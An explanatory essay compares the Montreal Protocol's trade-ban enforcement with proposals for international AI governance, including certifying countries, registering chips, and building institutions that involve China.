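Even a strict American law would not bind developers in China. Covering them would require an agreement between states, and such agreements often fail when they require states to give up something valuable. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an exception. Its members agreed to cut their production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined.

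The chemicals that did the most damage to the ozone layer were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and make insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and a thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. A country that gives up CFCs bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with the whole world, so it is tempted to free ride on other countries' cuts.

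### The terms of the treaty

Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their production and use of the five most common CFCs, then halve them by 2000, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Developing countries got ten extra years for each step and could increase their use in the meantime. They had argued that rich countries were responsible for almost all the CFCs already in the atmosphere. The treaty now controls nearly 100 substances.

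Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol would take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. A government could therefore ratify early without the risk of making cuts alone.

Under the original text of UNEP's *Article 4*, members had a year from when the treaty came into force to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states outside it. They were then to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those too. They also had to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-members and stop subsidising those exports. But members could still allow imports from a state that hadn't joined if it kept to the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it.

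The Montreal Protocol limits each member's consumption as well as its production, as Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 consumes 90. If the treaty had limited only production, that country could have closed a factory and bought the same chemicals abroad, a shift economists call leakage.

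In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer members' costs of complying. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett, and nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

UNEP says the protocol's 198 parties have phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances. It expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than emissions fell because the chemicals last so long. Outside the Antarctic, UNEP finds only limited evidence that total ozone has increased since 1996.

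### Why did everyone join?

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, considers the trade restrictions the main incentive for countries to join and comply. An example with invented numbers illustrates his argument. Ten identical countries each decide whether to give up CFCs. A country that does so loses 3, but every country, including that one, gains 1. Each country also gains 1 from trading with each of the other nine. A trade ban stops trade between treaty members and outsiders, but not within either group.

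| Others that have joined | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 9 |

Without a ban, a country's payoff is always 2 higher if it stays out. With a ban, it does better to stay out until six others have joined, and to join after that. This makes both universal membership and no membership stable.

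The ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by defecting whatever the others do, into a coordination game, in which each wants to do what most others do. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that this is the best result that linking trade to a shared benefit can achieve. Countries could still get stuck outside the treaty, but a rule on when it enters into force helps. If the treaty in the example took effect only after seven countries had ratified it, no country would have to accept the payoffs of −2 or 4 that early members get.

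Something similar seems to have happened in the real market. As more countries joined the protocol, the rest had fewer places to sell refrigerants, until staying out no longer made sense, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

Barrett says that members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. Many such threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the country making them. Members had something to gain from carrying out this one, since blocking the trade would keep CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

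Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with the chemicals. Experts concluded that the ban would be impractical, and members never adopted it.

### How much did the substitutes matter?

A rival explanation is that CFCs had become cheap to replace. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a more complicated account of DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s. By the end of that decade its scientists had identified several replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained available.

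In 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits. The substitutes were still projected to cost 5 to 10 times as much as the two main CFCs, but CFCs were a small part of an appliance's cost. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4 percent.

DuPont also stood to gain from a ban. CFCs earned it little by then, and it could sell substitutes at higher margins against fewer competitors. The substitutes needed a large market, which only governments could create by restricting CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe stress that the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and the threat of American regulation also influenced the company.

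DuPont had good reason to want other countries included. In 1978 the United States had banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols, but European governments refused to follow. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, puts more weight on the benefits to the United States. American officials estimated that ozone loss would cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165. President Reagan's economic advisers concluded that preventing such deaths was worth far more than controls on CFCs would cost. The United States would have gained from making the required cuts even if no other country had made them. Sunstein therefore denies that the treaty solved a prisoner's dilemma for the countries that mattered most, and points out that many of them cut their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required.

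Sunstein's explanation works well for the United States, but less well for countries that saw more to gain from CFCs. India, for example, planned to produce and use more of them and at first resisted joining. For such countries, the trade restrictions and the Fund probably mattered more. Their effects are hard to separate because both rewarded the same countries for joining. The effect of the trade restrictions is also hard to measure because members never carried out the threat to impose them.

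Barrett calls the Montreal Protocol's starting conditions "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harmed every country, the benefits of action far exceeded the costs, and the companies that made the ozone-depleting chemicals were best placed to make the replacements. He argues that the treaty's design still made a large difference, and that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

### A treaty without a credible penalty

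The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had a threshold for entry into force but no trade measures comparable to those in the Montreal Protocol. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but its emissions were about 30 percent above its target in 2005. Sunstein attributes the treaties' different results mainly to costs and benefits, since influential studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than the country would gain. Barrett puts more emphasis on enforcement. Kyoto was weaker in both respects, so comparing the two treaties doesn't show which mattered more.

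Kyoto's penalty required a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes in the first period to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But each country had to agree to its own limit for the next period, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel the penalty. AI developers have a similar freedom when a state law requires them to follow a safety framework that they can rewrite.

Barrett is also sceptical of conditional offers like those AI developers made in 2026. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries adopted the same one, but dropped the plan when they refused. Before Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15 percent if other rich countries did the same, and eventually settled for 8. Others can refuse a conditional offer without penalty, whereas a country that refused to join the Montreal Protocol stood to lose a market under its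 trade rules.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want to give AI standards similar force. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum rules for AI and show that its regulator could enforce them.

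Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs. A country that adopted a strict law but never inspected a data centre could lose its certificate, which would hurt all its AI companies, even the careful ones. Those companies would then have a reason to ask for a better regulator.

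The standards could require a country to license three things:

- models whose training takes more than, for example, 10²⁴ calculations
- companies that train such models
- large data centres, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers

Civil aviation works in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country oversees its airlines. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but the American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the European Union have related rules. An airline that wants to fly to the largest markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home.

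National regulators would inspect their own developers, which should help to protect commercial secrets. If international inspectors examined the most advanced companies directly, they could learn training methods that other governments want. A small country without enough experts could ask the new organization to inspect its companies, but it would still have to punish violations itself.

Treaties often fail at enforcement because each member would rather let another member punish the offender. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. They acknowledge that if a large market left, others might leave too in order to keep trading with it. Something similar happened to the banks' climate alliance.

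They cite encouraging figures from other industries. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, reported that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. The aviation figures don't show how much of the improvement came from ICAO rather than better aircraft, and the compliance figures measure whether countries adopted rules, not whether criminals laundered less money. Both examples do show that countries will accept outside audits of their regulators when access to markets depends on the result.

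The import ban looks like the weakest part of the plan. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design it. Montreal's experts rejected a ban on goods made with CFCs for the same reason. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Bans on selling AI services directly or on exporting chips would be easier to enforce.

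The chip ban also comes closer to meeting Barrett's test of a credible threat. Countries that withhold chips from a badly regulated country make it harder to build dangerous models there, so they gain some safety by carrying out the threat. The ban also reduces chip sales, and the exporting country bears most of that loss.

### Four institutions for different jobs

Trager's organization would mainly make and enforce rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of functions and describes four possible institutions.

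| Institution | Purpose | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on benefits and risks | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Little settled research, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | ICAO | Slow standards, reluctant states |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous technology |
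| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers models and computing power | CERN, the physics laboratory | Getting access to models, taking researchers away from developers |

Trager's plan is a detailed version of the Governance Organization, and Ho and colleagues also mention import restrictions as a way to get countries to join. Trager, Ho and Allison Carnegie worked on both papers, so the two are not independent endorsements of the idea. Ho was at Google DeepMind, and one co-author was at OpenAI.

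The ozone treaty had counterparts to several of these institutions. In a 1986 assessment, a group from NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that growing use of CFCs would cause large losses of ozone, which helped pave the way for negotiations. A Commission on Frontier AI could do the same for AI, but it would start with much less research than the climate panel, whose 2021 report drew on 14,000 scientific papers.

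Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative could act like the Multilateral Fund by giving countries that accept the rules access to advanced AI. But they see a danger that someone could turn the systems it provides into weapons. The Fund did not have this problem because it helped countries switch to safer chemicals.

### What governments have built so far

Governments have made more progress on research and discussion than on enforcement. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched a network of government AI safety institutes. China was not among them. In the network's first joint test, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined an openly available model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and,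 in 2025, the risk that AI agents might leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks.

A certifying body would need this kind of work, because two countries can't enforce the same safety threshold if their tests give different results. But the network can't require a developer to submit a model or stop a country from buying one.

The AI summits have produced statements that governments can sign without changing their laws. The United States and China both signed the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The Seoul summit six months later is best known for the safety commitments that AI companies made. In Paris in February 2025, China was among about 60 signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a growing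 industry. Britain said the text did not give enough practical detail on global governance or deal adequately with national security.

In February 2026, the United States and China were again both among the signatories when more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration at the summit in New Delhi. Like the earlier statements, it was not binding, so it was easy to sign, just as the banks' climate alliance was easy to join.

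The United Nations has set up something close to Ho's Commission. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, limited to non-military AI, to publish assessments that inform policy without prescribing it. It also created a dialogue for governments to discuss AI governance, and scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

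American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not provide for inspections or limit the AI systems that either country could build.

China has said it wants more international governance, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The state newspaper *Global Times* attacked Amodei's pacing plan. That does not rule out an official agreement, but China could support a global body and still reject a slowdown that it expects would keep it behind.

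### Why AI is harder to control than CFCs

Advanced AI could help a country find weaknesses in an enemy's computers or design new weapons, whereas no army depended on CFCs for superiority over its rivals. A government that accepts limits on AI may therefore fear losing a war as well as a market. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their plan because arms control is slow and often fails. They expect methods that work for civilian AI to help with military systems later. The exclusion could still leave a large gap, since a government could move a forbidden project into a military laboratory.

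AI models are also much easier to copy than CFCs, which a country had to keep manufacturing if it wanted more. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more groups could use a stolen model than could have built one.

Training also gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for $1 million in four years. A treaty that covered every capable developer when states signed it could soon miss many new ones. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to watch far more companies.

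Ozone treaty officials could compare reported production with trade records and atmospheric measurements, but no instrument can detect a dangerous AI model from a distance. Inspectors might find a large data centre, but they would need to know what its chips were computing. Governments will be reluctant to reveal that to a rival, so Ho and colleagues suggest automated monitoring that might check a training run without exposing its secrets.

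AI also has no equivalent of the new refrigerants. DuPont supported the ozone treaty partly because it could sell a replacement that did the same job. No developer can yet offer a way to build AI that is known to be safe and keeps all the commercial and military advantages. If researchers found one, the developers that mastered it first might lobby for a ban on the alternatives, as DuPont did. Research like that of Ho's proposed AI Safety Project could therefore make a treaty easier to reach.

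Public understanding of the danger also helped. People already knew about skin cancer, and the ozone hole was easy to picture. AI experts still disagree about whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and governments that judge the risks differently will also differ in how much they are willing to give up to reduce them.

### Where control would be easier

There are so few frontier developers that a handful of national regulators could cover them all, at least for a while. The CFC industry was similarly concentrated, so a few producers could change the politics by changing sides.

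Chips offer the best point of control because they are physical objects that can be in only one place at a time, and a few countries dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Ho and colleagues note that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted such exports to China by 2023. Trager and colleagues propose a register that gives each specialised chip an identity number and records its owner, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency helps track nuclear material.

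A register would be most useful for finding new training projects, because it shows where large numbers of chips are. It would do little about a stolen model, which could run on far fewer chips than training requires. States would therefore also need to protect model weights from theft.

### Start small, or start with China?

A small group of friendly countries could agree much faster than the whole world. Its members would share sensitive test results more willingly and trust each other's judgement when they could not share the results. Ho and colleagues say urgent risks may need action by such a group first. Trager and colleagues add that the possibility of a smaller agreement can make a wider one easier to negotiate, because states that obstruct the talks know the others can go ahead without them.

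The group could grow as Barrett describes if it controlled enough chips and customers to put non-members at a disadvantage. It could also test its rules on a few countries before asking others to accept them.

A country with strong military reasons to stay out would be the hardest to attract. In the example with ten countries, suppose one country gives up 7 by joining instead of 3. Once seven others have joined, it ends up with 8 if it joins and 9 if it stays out, so the trade ban alone no longer persuades it to join. An offer worth 2, perhaps in chips or access to advanced models, would raise the value of joining to 10, and the country would then join.

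If that country is China, waiting for the group to grow could be dangerous. A small group can usefully share research and standards without China, but slowing frontier AI development is like Schelling's whaling problem, because a Chinese developer that kept going could undo the group's restraint. A lasting slowdown therefore requires Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, even if that step comes last.

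There is also a political case for including China early. Countries that did not help to write the rules may see them as illegitimate, and Ho and colleagues warn that a club can find it harder to recruit others later. Barrett similarly argues that harsh trade restrictions in support of an unfair climate agreement might only provoke a trade war. China's market is large enough for it to retaliate against such restrictions.

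Including China from the start would probably make negotiations take longer, and China and the United States might each try to use inspections to learn the other's secrets. National regulators could reduce that risk by doing the inspections themselves, but each side would then have to trust the other's regulator. Trager and colleagues suggest that a basic global standard could exist alongside stricter rules among allies. China could help write the basic standard while the allies kept their most sensitive methods to themselves.

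Existing American chip controls make this harder. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, a country would need certification to receive chips but could still be refused them for other reasons. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, let members keep buying from an outside state that met the treaty's limits. If China expects to be denied the best chips however carefully it regulates AI, the threat of withholding them gives it no reason to join.
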